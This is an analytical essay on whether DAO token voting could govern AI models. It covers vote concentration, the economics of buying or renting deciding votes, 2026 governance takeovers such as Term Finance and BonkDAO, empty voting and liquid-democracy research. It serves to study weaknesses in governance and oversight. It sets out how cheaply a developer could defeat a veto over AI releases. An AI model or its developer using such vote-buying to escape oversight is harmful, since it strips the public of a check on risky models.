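Many holders hand their tokens to an intermediary such as Convex, which locks them for the full term, renews the lock as needed and keeps the votes. The holders get substitute tokens, through which they receive their profits. They can sell the substitutes at any time, often at a large discount, but cannot exchange them with Convex for the originals.

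Convex has 53% of the votes in Curve and 46% in Frax, another financial DAO with a maximum lock of four years. The intermediary StakeDAO has 57% in Angle, which has the same maximum. Balancer's maximum lock is only one year, yet the intermediary Aura has 65% of its votes, the highest share of the four. Shortening the lock therefore may not reduce concentration. All four DAOs pay out profits according to voting power, which gives holders a reason to seek the maximum lock, whatever its length.

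The rules also favour intermediaries over people who lock their own tokens. If an intermediary and a group of independent holders have each locked 50,000 tokens in a DAO like Curve, the intermediary has 50,000 votes because it always renews. The independent holders have only 25,000 if their locks have two years left on average. The intermediary then has two-thirds of the votes with half of the locked tokens. Since only about 38% of Curve's tokens are staked, Convex's majority probably comes from a fifth of all tokens or fewer.

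The holders willingly traded votes they didn't value for income, so nobody had to bribe or deceive them. A DAO that oversaw AI would probably face the same problem if it paid people for locking up tokens, because many would lock them for the income alone.

### Do large holders vote well because they have most to lose?

A defender of token voting could accept all these figures and still argue that concentration does little harm, because it gives votes to the people who will use them most carefully. Someone who owns 40% of the tokens bears 40% of the loss when a bad decision lowers their value, and so has good reason to study the question.

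Fritsch and colleagues found that the largest delegates, who together held at least 90% of the votes, disagreed with the other delegates on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals and 1 of 10 Uniswap proposals. Large owners also sometimes delegate their voting power. Blockworks' *A16z Delegated to Group that Opposed Its Vote on Uniswap* reported that a16z owned about 64 million Uniswap tokens but had delegated many of them to others. One recipient, a blockchain group at the University of Michigan, voted for a proposal that a16z opposed. At the time of the report, a16z's side was losing by 62% to 38%.

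However, agreement between large and small delegates is weak evidence of good judgement. Both DAOs test proposals in preliminary rounds, so unpopular ones may never reach the final vote, and small delegates may follow the large ones. The argument also assumes that voters own the tokens they vote with. That was roughly true of Compound and Uniswap in 2022, where delegates who got at least half their votes from a single holder held more than 90% of delegated votes. That holder may often have been the delegate. In ENS, delegates with broader support held about 60% of the votes, and they may not have had their own wealth at stake. Convex votes mainly with tokens whose profits go to its customers. Even voters who own their tokens can avoid the loss by making an offsetting bet, like the one described in *Votes as buy orders*, or by selling in time.

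Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, tested the argument more directly. In their mathematical model, one large holder can push through a proposal that makes the DAO's service worse for everyone but brings that holder a private gain. Leaving aside the cost of selling the tokens later, the holder goes ahead if

private gain > loss on the holder's own tokens + extra cost of buying the missing votes.

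A bigger stake raises the first cost but lowers the second. Suppose a DAO has 1,000,000 tokens worth $1 each, and a proposal that needs half of all tokens to pass would destroy 20% of their value. Buying many tokens quickly drives up the price, so in the model the extra cost rises with the square of the amount bought. In this example, it is $1 million times the square of the share of all tokens the buyer still needs to reach half.

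| Holder's stake | Loss on own tokens | Cost of missing votes | Private gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20,000 | $160,000 | $180,000 |
| 40% | $80,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 60% | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |

The holder with 40% is the most dangerous, because a harmful vote becomes worthwhile for them at half the private gain the 10% holder would need. The holder with 60% can win without buying any tokens but would suffer more from the damage. Han and colleagues find this pattern whenever buying tokens in bulk is costly enough. In their model, a large stake deters its owner from harmful votes mainly when it is very large.

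They then looked at 570 DAOs that held votes between July 2020 and September 2024. A rise of one standard deviation in the HHI of voting power was associated with 3.9 percentage points lower growth in user deposits the following week. Growth was slowest when the largest holders had intermediate stakes, as the model predicts. The results were similar for growth in the number of users. This evidence is indirect, because deposits rise and fall for many reasons and the study did not identify particular harmful votes. Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable link between concentration and token returns, but their sample was much smaller and they had only one snapshot of each DAO's voting power.

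In all these cases, the damage eventually reaches the token. A 2020 vote at MakerDAO shows what can happen when much of it falls on others. MakerDAO lends a digital currency to people who deposit other cryptocurrency as security. When prices crashed in March that year, its automatic auctions sold some of that security for nothing, and hundreds of borrowers lost everything they had deposited, according to The Defiant's *Maker Votes to Not Compensate Black Thursday Victims*. Token holders then voted on whether to compensate the borrowers.

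ForkLog's *MakerDAO will not compensate users' losses after 'Black Thursday'* reported that 38 voters holding 87,899 tokens took part, and that 65% of those tokens were voted against compensation. The plan would have paid the borrowers in newly created MakerDAO tokens. CoinDesk pointed out that this gave holders a reason to refuse, since new tokens would make their own worth less. MakerDAO had already created and sold new tokens after the crash to cover $2.5 million of its own bad debt.

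Voters may have had better reasons, such as a belief that borrowers had accepted the risk. But they would have had to pay the claim themselves, which gave them a financial interest in turning the victims down, and borrowers who owned no tokens could not vote.

MakerDAO's borrowers were at least its customers, and a DAO's token will eventually fall if it drives its customers away. The people an AI model harms, such as the victims of a fraud it made easier, may be neither token holders nor users. If a DAO votes on whether to release such a model and their losses never affect the token, the middle term of the inequality drops to zero. In the example above, the private gain needed then falls to $160,000 for the holder with 10%, $10,000 for the holder with 40%, and nothing for the holder with 60%, which leaves the largest holder, on whom the argument relies most, the least restrained.

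Legal liability could restore some of the discipline, because large holders would again have something to lose if victims could sue and the token's price fell as a result. But their losses would be limited to what the courts could make the DAO or the developer pay, which may be far less than the harm.

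## What does it cost to buy or rent a deciding vote?

Han and colleagues' model describes someone who already owns part of a DAO. An outsider has to buy or borrow every vote, but this often costs very little. In 2026, attackers took control of several DAOs for far less than the value of the assets those DAOs controlled, in one case for about $1,000.

### The break-even condition

Buying a deciding vote pays when

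gain > tokens needed × price + price rise caused by buying − resale value.

The buyer's expected gain is the value of the result to them multiplied by how much the purchase raises the chance of getting it. For example, raising the chance of a $5 million gain from 20% to 70% is worth $2.5 million. The number of tokens needed depends on the quorum and on how others vote, and it can be a tiny part of the supply. A large order raises the price because the buyer uses up the cheapest offers first and then has to accept more expensive ones.

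The cost of buying votes is the price of the tokens minus their resale value. A buyer who pays $100,000 for tokens and sells them for $90,000 after the vote has spent $10,000 on the votes.

Some DAOs meet the condition even if their tokens become worthless after the vote, because their treasuries are worth more than a controlling stake. Protos' *Maker DAO drama flares amid proposal to tackle 'governance attack'* describes a group nicknamed the RFV Raiders that looked for such DAOs and targeted two, Rook and Aragon, in 2023. It is disputable whether this is an attack or activist investing, since investors also buy shares in ordinary companies to get at idle cash.

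The DAO with a veto over model updates, from the first section, has 1,000,000 tokens worth $1 each. In the hypothetical vote, delegates cast 55,000 votes for the veto and 35,000 against. Suppose the developer gains $5 million if the veto fails. The veto passes only if votes for it exceed votes against, so the developer can defeat it with a tie, which takes 20,000 more votes against.

The table shows the cost of buying the deciding votes, and the cost if opposition to the update were much stronger. It assumes that the developer buys from holders who would not have voted, and that the token loses 20% of its value when the veto fails. As in the earlier example, the price rise is $1 million times the square of the share bought. The table leaves out the cost of selling in bulk.

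| How everyone else votes | Tokens needed | Cost at $1 each | Price rise | Resale value | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55,000 for, 35,000 against | 20,000 | $20,000 | $400 | $16,000 | $4,400 |
| The usual 100,000 votes, all for | 100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Every other token, all for | 500,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 | $350,000 |

Even in the last row, where every other holder supports the veto, the developer's gain is 14 times the net cost. This is unsurprising, since all the tokens together were worth only a fifth of the gain.

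A more valuable DAO would be safer, but the value it needs depends on turnout. In the first row, the net cost is 0.44% of the value of all tokens. If costs grow in proportion to that value, the tokens would have to be worth more than $1.1 billion before the purchase became unprofitable. In the last row, where turnout is full, the net cost is 35% of the total, so about $14 million would be enough. Raising turnout from the first row's level to 100% therefore protects this DAO as much as an eightyfold rise in its token price.

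The developer might avoid the 20% fall. The software fixes each account's voting power after the first day, so the developer can sell during the week of voting, before the result affects the price. The cost is then only what the developer loses by buying and selling in a hurry.

For renting, the rental fee replaces the price, and the other two terms disappear because the borrower neither buys nor sells:

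gain > tokens needed × rental fee per token.

If lenders charge 10% interest a year, borrowing 20,000 of these tokens for two days costs about $11. Borrowing 500,000 costs about $274, if that many are available. Lenders usually require collateral worth more than the loan, so the borrower needs some capital but gets it back. At that rate, a $5 million gain would cover two days' interest on 2% of a DAO's tokens even if all its tokens together were worth $450 billion.

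In practice, lenders would run out of tokens or raise their fees long before that. The example still shows why a token's price is a poor guide to the cost of a vote when people can rent votes.

### Term Finance: a veto that nobody used

Term Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, is the closest of the 2026 cases to the invented DAO, because its voters also held a veto. Its vaults pooled depositors' money and lent it out. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) explains that changes to the vaults had to wait seven days, during which depositors could vote to block them.

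Depositors had to convert their vault shares into separate voting tokens before they could vote, and almost none did. According to *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, an incident report by Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such losses, five veto votes between August 2025 and June 2026 drew no voters. In the vault that held ether, Ethereum's currency, only one account could vote, and it had 0.05 of a share.

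On 17 August 2026, an attacker deposited half an ether in that vault and converted the shares into 90.66% of the votes. Four days later, a $5 deposit in each of five other vaults bought all the votes in that vault. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* values the half ether at $951, but it would be worth about $1,200 at the ether price implied by The Block's loss figures for 23 August. Nexus Mutual's phrase "Turning $30 into $8.47 million" covers only the five smaller purchases.

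With 0.05 of a share on the other side, the attacker could have bought a majority for a little over $100 instead of $951.

The quorum requirement gave no protection. *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026) puts it at 5% of the voting tokens. A single voter could meet it because the software measured participation against converted shares rather than all deposits. There was also no minimum holding for making a proposal.

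The attacker's proposals had the same title as routine veto votes, and they stayed open for about six days without anyone raising the alarm. After the vote closed on 23 August, the attacker used the majority to switch off the seven-day delay and then took about $8.47 million. When Sentora wrote its analysis, reports still differed on why the delay had failed. Nexus Mutual and Anmol both found that the vote itself had set the delay to zero. Anmol adds that Term has not explained publicly whether it meant to give voters that power.

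The largest depositor in the ether vault converted 2,837 shares more than an hour after the theft. Nexus Mutual's figures imply that this was nearly the whole vault. The theft of 2,842 ether cut the value of a share by 97.1%, so the vault must have held about 2,927 ether, or some 2,839 shares. The attacker therefore took control with less than 0.02% of the vault, even though this depositor owned almost all of it. The depositor had a strong financial reason to pay attention and could have outvoted the attacker at any time that week.

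Other late conversions did deprive the attacker of the majority in two of the smaller vaults' DAOs, and two lending strategies in the ether vault were spared, according to Nexus Mutual. Term Labs, the company behind the service, then removed the DAOs' powers and closed the vaults. The attacker's own shares in the ether vault lost 97% of their value, as everyone else's did, but that loss was about $1,000, against a gain of more than $8 million.

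### Neutron: cheap votes over other people's money

Neutron is a blockchain in the Cosmos family, a group of connected networks. Its developers had put it into long-term maintenance earlier in 2026, but two applications on it, Astroport and Drop, still held funds. According to *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026), an attacker reportedly spent $20,199 on Neutron's tokens in September and passed a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". The proposal gave the attacker control of both Astroport, which held $4.9 million, and Drop, which held $4.4 million.

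The votes were cheap because few people wanted the token of a chain with little future. But most of the money within reach of the vote belonged to the applications and their users, and it had not fallen with the token's price. The gain in the break-even condition therefore no longer tracked the price of the votes.

Timing also helped the attacker. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), a summary of a report in The Defiant, reports that the attacker staked the bought tokens 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed. Opponents had almost no time to notice the new votes, let alone acquire their own.

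The attacker kept about a fifth of the money. Neutron's operators paused the chain, which trapped an estimated $5 million, and the validators of Cosmos Hub, a neighbouring network, stopped that chain too. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that the attacker had already moved $1.8 million to Ethereum. During the pause, the Hub's validators transferred some of the rest from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by a group of their own companies. White gives the amount as 1.73 million ATOM, the Hub's currency, while Toon and Whale Alert give about 1.2 million.

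Even after this unusually forceful response, the attacker had made about 89 times what the votes cost. The rescue also put Cosmos Hub out of service for more than 24 hours, although nobody had attacked the Hub. The rescue worked because a small group could override the ledger, the kind of central control that token voting is meant to make unnecessary.

### BonkDAO: when a higher token price doesn't help

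BonkDAO manages the treasury of BONK, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. Estimates of what a buyer paid for its votes range from $4.09 million, according to the security firm Hypernative (2026), to about $4.4 million, according to Halborn, another security firm.

The proposal, submitted on 30 June 2026, was supposedly about rewarding people who voted yes. Halborn reports that it contained a hidden instruction to transfer 4.43 trillion BONK from the treasury. Passing it required votes from about 1% of the token supply, and the attacker bought 1.003%. Opponents cast only about 710 million votes against the attacker's 882 billion, so the threshold, rather than the opposition, determined how much the attacker had to buy.

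Rekt's *BonkDAO* reports three yes votes in total. The vote closed on 6 July, and the treasury lost about $20 million in the same block of transactions that recorded the result. BonkDAO had no timelock to delay the transfer, so nobody had a chance to inspect what had passed.

The attacker paid for votes in BONK and took BONK out of the treasury, so a higher price would not have protected it. Doubling the price would have doubled both the cost and the gain. The treasury held five times as many tokens as it took to control it, so the purchase was profitable at any price. A fall in price before the attacker sold the stolen tokens could still have hurt, but it would have taken a fall of more than three-quarters to wipe out the profit.

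Nothing stopped or reversed the transfer. According to QuillAudits, BonkDAO said it had identified the exchange wallets used to buy the votes and had notified the police. Exchanges usually know who their customers are, so the attacker may still face a penalty that the break-even condition leaves out.

### How common are such purchases?

The low price of votes matters less when other holders vote too. In March 2026, an attacker spent about $1,800 on tokens of the lending service Moonwell to push a proposal that put $1.08 million at risk. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* reported that the proposal quickly reached its quorum, but that later votes turned against it.

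Sentora cites figures from DefiLlama, a data site, showing that five governance attacks in 2026 before the one on Term Finance caused losses of about $25.1 million. BonkDAO accounts for most of that. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven affected protocols and about $22 million in losses over roughly eight weeks of the summer, but some of those attackers took over the keys that sign transactions rather than buying votes. In one clear purchase on its list, an attacker bought most of Token of Power's very small token supply and caused losses of $1.59 million.

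Sentora expects more attacks for two reasons. The tokens of small projects have fallen in price faster than the assets they control, as happened at Neutron. AI models have also made it easier to search public code and voting records for DAOs with few voters and large balances. Both reasons are plausible, but Blockaid and Nexus Mutual earn money from fear of such attacks, and nobody has measured how much AI contributed to any attack.

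### Flash loans and exchange deposits

None of these buyers needed to rent, because buying was so cheap. The best-known rental is the April 2022 attack on Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. The attacker rented the deciding vote with a flash loan, which is repaid within the same transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, according to The Block's report on Term Finance.

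The loan was about $1 billion. The attacker used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to carry out a proposal immediately under an emergency rule. Beanstalk counted voting power at the moment of decision, so the attacker could use these votes despite having held none a few seconds earlier. The attacker kept less than half of what Beanstalk lost, and much of the rest disappeared as its currency collapsed.

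A flash loan is the extreme case of the rental formula. If the borrower fails to repay, the software cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender risks nothing, needs no security and charges only a small fraction of 1%. A person with almost no money can therefore control a billion dollars' worth of votes. A snapshot like the one in the invented DAO would prevent this.

An exchange doesn't have to pay to borrow votes, because its customers have already deposited the tokens. In 2022, Binance registered customers' Uniswap tokens for voting, apparently by accident, but in 2020 exchanges did vote with customers' deposits on Steem, a social media blockchain.

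Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain company Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind the Steem blockchain, in February 2020. The purchase included a large stake that Steemit had said it would not use for voting. The blockchain's elected operators did not trust Sun to keep that promise and froze the stake. On 2 March, three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, staked their customers' tokens and used them to vote for Sun's candidates, who replaced the 20 leading operators.

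Binance and Huobi said they had thought they were supporting a routine technical upgrade, and withdrew their votes after an outcry. Their customers had been exposed to a risk without being asked, because Steem released staked tokens in instalments over 13 weeks and the exchanges might not have been able to repay everyone in the meantime. Many of Sun's opponents moved later that month to Hive, a copy of the blockchain that excluded Steemit's stake.

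The drawbacks of these votes for the exchanges were angry customers and the trouble of locking up deposits. Neither depends on the token's price or would be included in a calculation of what a majority costs on the market.

### Paying people for their votes

A buyer can also leave the tokens with their owners and pay for votes on a single decision. The platform LobbyFi openly sold votes in the DAO of the blockchain Arbitrum. Holders delegated tokens to LobbyFi, which offered their combined votes for sale on each proposal and gave them most of the proceeds.

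In April 2025, a buyer paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for votes attached to more than 19 million tokens, worth roughly $6.5 million. The buyer used them in an election for a committee that would oversee the DAO's new operating company. The fee was about 0.15% of the tokens' value. At that rate, the 20,000 votes the developer needs in the invented DAO would cost about $30.

Votes can be this cheap because one holder's vote rarely changes the result. Suppose 200 people each own 100 tokens of the DAO, and each thinks their vote has a 1% chance of deciding whether the veto passes. If the token falls by 20% when the veto fails, each of them loses $20. But selling the vote raises the chance of that loss by only one percentage point, so the expected cost to the seller is 20 cents, and any higher offer is worth taking. The developer could get all 20,000 votes for a little over $40, and the fall in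 price would cost the token holders $200,000 altogether.

The harm in this example comes from all the sellers choosing to sell, though none of them is careless or dishonest. Each has correctly worked out that their own refusal would make almost no difference.

Paying people who were going to vote the other way can be cheaper still. Each switched vote narrows the margin by two, so the developer would need 10,000 votes instead of 20,000. Paying off either of the two large delegates who supported the veto would be enough. A delegate who owns few of the tokens they vote with loses little when the token price falls.

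The exchange Curve has a more expensive market for votes. Holders of its token regularly vote on how to divide newly created tokens among the exchange's trading pools. Other projects pay these holders, including those who vote through Convex, to support the pools that trade the projects' own currencies. The payments go through public marketplaces such as Votium, and many holders regard them as ordinary income.

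Votes in Curve cost more partly because many projects want them. A project that expects $100,000 in new tokens for its pool can offer up to that amount for votes, and competition pushes the price towards that limit. Bidding over an AI veto would probably be less balanced. The developer could offer up to $5 million to defeat the veto, but the people the update might harm are scattered, may not know they are at risk, and have no easy way to pool their money. A rival company might bid on their side, though only to delay the update.

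Vote sales depend on trust, which buyers and sellers often lack. A buyer wants proof that the seller voted as agreed, and a seller wants to be sure of getting paid. In a 2018 article on vote buying, the computer scientists Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels described how software could guarantee both. They also warned of "dark DAOs", hidden pools that would buy votes automatically without revealing who had joined or how many votes they had.

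Secrecy would make a deciding vote cheaper to buy and the buyer less likely to be punished. At Moonwell, holders could see a hostile majority forming and vote against it. If the pool were hidden, they would have no reason to turn out, so the number of tokens needed to win would stay low until the vote closed. Juels and other researchers have since built a prototype of such a pool. It is hard to know whether anyone has used one for real, because a successful pool would look like ordinary voting.

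### Empty voting in company law

Shareholders learned to separate votes from ownership long before token holders did. In *The New Vote Buying* (2006), the American law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black called this "empty voting", which means holding more votes than one's economic interest in the company justifies.

Some cases involve simple borrowing. In 2002, the investment fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of British Land, a property company, and wanted it broken up. Laxey borrowed shares shortly before the date that determined who could vote. It had about 9% of the votes at the annual meeting, but still lost. The lenders kept the risk of any fall in the price of the shares they had lent.

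The case of the hedge fund Perry is closer to the problem with AI. In 2004, the drug company Mylan agreed to buy another drug company, King, for well above its market price. Perry owned King shares and would profit if the deal went through, but the deal needed the support of Mylan's shareholders. Perry therefore bought nearly 10% of Mylan and used contracts with banks to pass on the risk of changes in Mylan's share price. This gave it as many votes as one of Mylan's largest shareholders, but no financial stake in Mylan's success. Because it owned King shares, it would gain if Mylan paid too much.

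Mylan abandoned the deal before its shareholders voted. In 2009, the American securities regulator fined Perry $150,000 for failing to disclose its holding in time, not for separating the votes from the risk.

A developer that bought tokens to defeat a veto would be in Perry's position even without contracts to pass on the risk. It would own part of an organisation whose decisions it wanted to go wrong, because it would profit elsewhere.

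### What changes when the vote is about AI

The attackers in the 2026 cases took money that the votes controlled, which limited their gain. A DAO can lower that limit by keeping less in its treasury. The buyer of an AI veto would profit outside the organisation, from earlier sales of a model or the failure of a competitor's model. The DAO can't reduce those profits and may not know how large they are.

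A falling token price would also deter the developer in the invented DAO less than it would have deterred BonkDAO's attacker. The attacker received BONK, and so had a reason to worry about its price, but the developer's own customers would pay it. If the tokens became worthless after the vote, the net cost would rise from $4,400 to $20,400 in the first row of the table and from $350,000 to $750,000 in the last row, both still far below $5 million.

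In other respects, an AI developer would be easier to deter than these thieves, who acted anonymously, because it is a known company with customers and regulators. The expected penalty counts as a cost in the break-even condition. If the developer expects a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost it $60 million in fines and lost business, the expected penalty is $6 million and the purchase is no longer profitable. This assumes that a rule forbids buying such votes and that someone can trace them. Voting down a veto with tokens bought on the open market may not be a crime, though taking a treasury by deception likely is.

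A failed veto may also be easier to reverse than a theft. Holders who realised what had happened could register their tokens and vote again the next week, and the developer would have to win every time. That makes one-off rentals less useful and favours a lasting majority, which costs more. But a second vote could only stop further use of the model, not undo harm already done, and it would achieve little if the developer had published the model for download. The Cosmos validators could return some of the money because it was still on a ledger they controlled.

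The lists of attacks also don't show how often people buy votes on questions other than money. The losses at Term Finance and BonkDAO were noticed because millions of dollars disappeared. If someone buys the last 20,000 votes needed to defeat a veto, the only public sign may be a close result.

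## Do delegated votes produce better decisions or fewer deciders?

A delegate can acquire a deciding vote without paying for it, because holders give their votes away. In liquid democracy, the fullest version of this idea, each member either votes directly or passes the vote to someone they trust. Members can choose a different person for each issue and take the vote back later. The recipient may also pass it on. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Chloe, Chloe casts three votes.

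The idea is much older than blockchains. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, trace it to an 1884 book by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, who suggested letting election candidates pass on their votes. Google tried liquid democracy for three years on minor internal decisions, according to Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*

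There is little evidence that delegation raises participation. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) treats higher participation as a design premise, not a finding. The argument that delegation improves decisions by moving votes to people with more expertise seems stronger, but it can fail even when everyone picks a delegate who knows more than they do.

### Eleven voters and one expert

Suppose eleven people must decide whether an AI model is safe to release. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has a probability of

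Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, or about 0.753.

If all eleven delegate to an outside expert who is right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. The expert is better than any of them, but nobody is left to outvote the expert when the expert is wrong. A larger group would lose more, because a majority of 101 such voters would be right about 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet described this advantage of large groups in 1785.

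A little delegation can still help. Suppose the expert is one of the eleven members, and the other ten are each right 60% of the time.

| Members who delegate to the expert | Votes the expert casts | Chance of the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 77.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 77.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 76.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 73.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 71.1% |
| 5 or more | 6 or more | 70.0% |

The first delegation improves the group's decisions very slightly, but the second makes them worse than they were with no delegation. After the fifth, the expert has a majority, so the other members' votes no longer affect the outcome.

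All this assumes that people who don't delegate will vote. If only five of the original eleven voted, their majority would be right 68% of the time, and delegating to the expert would be an improvement. If seven voted, their majority would be right 71% of the time, slightly more often than the expert. Delegation therefore looks much better in a DAO where 90% of tokens go unused than in a committee where everyone votes.

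### When is delegation safe?

Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia proved that the problem goes beyond unlucky examples. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) sets out the assumptions behind that proof. Voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with some fixed probability, independently of the others. A social network determines whom each voter can delegate to, and voters delegate only to people more likely to be right than they are. The delegation rule is local, meaning that each voter's choice depends only on their own connections.

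Kahng and his co-authors wanted a rule with two properties. The first, "do no harm", means that in large electorates the rule is never more than negligibly worse than direct voting. The second, "positive gain", means that it is better than direct voting in at least some cases. They proved that no local rule has both properties on every network.

In a star-shaped network, thousands of voters are each right 60% of the time, and the only better-informed person they know is the same expert, who is right 70% of the time. A rule that forbids delegation can't improve on direct voting. But if voters can delegate to a better-informed acquaintance, every vote may go to the expert, because no voter can see that all the others are delegating too.

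Several later results restore the benefit by changing an assumption. Kahng and his co-authors found one themselves, showing that both properties hold if a central authority limits the votes any delegate may collect to a number that grows more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the electorate's size. This limit is severe, since the square root of the natural logarithm of a million is less than 4. People could also get around it by agreeing privately to copy a popular delegate's ballot, which would leave the delegate with as much influence as before but make that influence harder to see. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018) take this objection seriously in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*.

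Halpern and colleagues dropped the social network and let anyone delegate to anyone. They studied three patterns of behaviour. In the first, people delegate at random to someone more competent. In the second, less competent people delegate more often, but they choose delegates regardless of competence. In the third, everyone is equally likely to delegate and tends to choose competent people. Delegation has both properties in all three cases, because the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, while the average vote becomes more accurate.

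Gölz and colleagues instead asked each delegator to name two acceptable people and let software choose between them to limit the most votes any delegate holds. In their model, if people pick delegates without favouring popular ones, this maximum grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the electorate's size, a quantity that is less than 3 for a million people. If each delegator names only one person, the maximum grows as a power of the electorate's size. Naming a third person lowers it only slightly more than naming two.

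These hopeful results depend mainly on the largest delegate's share of the vote becoming negligible as the electorate grows. DAOs don't meet that condition. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues examined, the largest delegate's share was 42%, and they found no reliable sign that bigger DAOs spread votes more evenly.

### People delegate too much

Mooers and colleagues proved a more encouraging theorem for small groups. If everyone knows who the experts are, and some of the other voters may be barely better than chance, there is always a stable pattern of behaviour in which some people delegate and the group makes better decisions than if everyone voted. However, only a few people should delegate.

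They tested whether real people would show this restraint. In the first experiment, 300 participants guessed whether a green or a purple box held a prize. Each received a hint and was told how likely it was to be correct. That probability was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Groups had either five members with one expert or fifteen with three. In some rounds non-experts could delegate to an expert, and in others they could abstain.

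In the groups of five, accuracy could in theory rise from 71.7% to 73.1% if about a fifth of the non-experts delegated their votes, but it would fall to 70% if all of them did. Across both group sizes, participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as was theoretically optimal, but abstained about as often as they should have.

Delegation and ordinary majority voting usually led to the same decision, so the real groups produced too few disagreements for a reliable comparison. The researchers used the recorded choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times. Among decisions where the two methods disagreed, majority voting was right more often in about 70% of simulated experiments with groups of five and 67% with groups of fifteen. The margin was small, with majority voting typically right in about 54% of the disagreements in groups of five.

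People may have delegated too much because they were shown numbers for how accurate they and the experts were. Someone with a 55% hint is right to delegate to a 70% expert if nobody else is voting, but it is easy to forget that the others face the same choice. The second experiment removed these numbers. Its 550 online participants watched 300 dots for one second and judged whether a small fraction of them were drifting left or right. The experts were the participants in the top fifth for recent accuracy. Delegation was still far more common than abstention, and majority voting beat delegation in 87% of simulated experiments with groups of five, 97% with groups of fifteen and 95% with a group of 125.

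The experiments in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* were more favorable to delegation. According to Mooers and colleagues, the participants knew one another, chose their own delegates and answered general-knowledge questions. The experiments found encouraging evidence that votes go to more competent people without concentrating on a few, but delegation did not produce significantly more correct answers than majority voting.

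These experiments are good evidence that people misjudge how much to delegate, but weaker evidence about DAOs, because the participants already had their information and were paid to focus on it. A token holder has to spend an evening reading a proposal first, and most won't. Abstention worked well in the laboratory, where the better-informed participants still voted. In a DAO, it would also mean that a hostile buyer needed fewer votes to win.

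### The German Pirate Party

The Pirate Party, a small German party that campaigned on internet freedom, adopted a liquid democracy platform called LiquidFeedback in 2010. Members used it to propose and vote on party positions, and could delegate their votes on a single issue, a whole policy area or everything. The magazine Der Spiegel wrote that one member's "vote was like a decree" because so many others had delegated their votes to him. He was a linguistics professor who held no party office.

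Kling and colleagues analysed the complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users, 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals and 14,964 delegations. Only 38 voters ever had more than 100 delegations, and inequality between delegates increased over time.

Delegates tended to vote more often than other users. The median user who received delegations had voted 64 times, compared with 42 for users who had delegated to someone and 8 for users overall. But people did not seem to choose delegates mainly for their views. Before the delegation, delegate and delegator had agreed on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, only ten percentage points more than two random users.

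The most powerful delegates were fairly restrained. When Kling and colleagues subtracted all delegated votes, 84.9% of results stayed the same. Delegates with enough votes to reverse a result did so only about a third of the time, and they sided with the majority more often than ordinary users. The researchers suspect social pressure, since votes were public and everyone could see when a large delegate's "no" defeated a proposal. They warn that this restraint may not last.

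The 84.9% figure probably understates the delegates' influence. It assumes that everyone who delegated would otherwise not have voted, and it leaves out proposals that members never made because they expected a delegate with many votes to object. Members were also uneasy about the delegates' power, and many users became inactive after a debate about it. Since a party position has no correct answer, the records can't show whether delegation led to better decisions.

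### Who collects votes in DAOs

*Fairness in Token Delegation* reports Gini coefficients for five DAOs: Aave, Compound, ENS, Uniswap and Nouns, a smaller project built around digital art. The coefficient for voting power is above 0.94 in all five. The study concludes that delegation often amplifies existing inequality, but its figures only partly support this. In Nouns, the coefficient rises from 0.75 for tokens to more than 0.94 for votes. In the other four, it was already above 0.99 for tokens, so it had almost no room to rise. In Uniswap, no more than eight addresses hold half of all tokens, while it takes 16 delegates to reach half of the delegated votes. But those eight addresses probably include the DAO's treasury, which doesn't vote.

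The study attributes this partly to Tally, a website where many holders choose a delegate. Visitors can sort delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random, and the first two options put the most powerful or popular delegates at the top. The study proposes recommending delegates who share a holder's interests, much as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat website compares a voter's opinions with the parties' positions.

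As a first step toward recommending delegates who share a holder's interests, the researchers used language models to extract topics from 15,259 forum posts by 391 account holders, whom they sorted into five groups, such as people mostly concerned with finance. They have not tested whether such recommendations would change anyone's choice. In the study's summary, they write that delegations are often misaligned with holders' priorities, but in the main text they report no comparison between holders and the delegates they chose. Matching by interests also wouldn't help holders find a delegate who knows more than they do, which is the main reason to delegate a technical question.

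In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied which wallets attract delegated votes. They followed 84 wallets that had been among the five largest voters in at least one of 48 Uniswap votes between September 2020 and April 2022. Having 1% more votes of their own was associated with receiving about 1.6% fewer from others. This counts against the argument that token voting gives power to those with the most to lose. Holders may have wanted to spread power, but their delegations favored people with less at stake.

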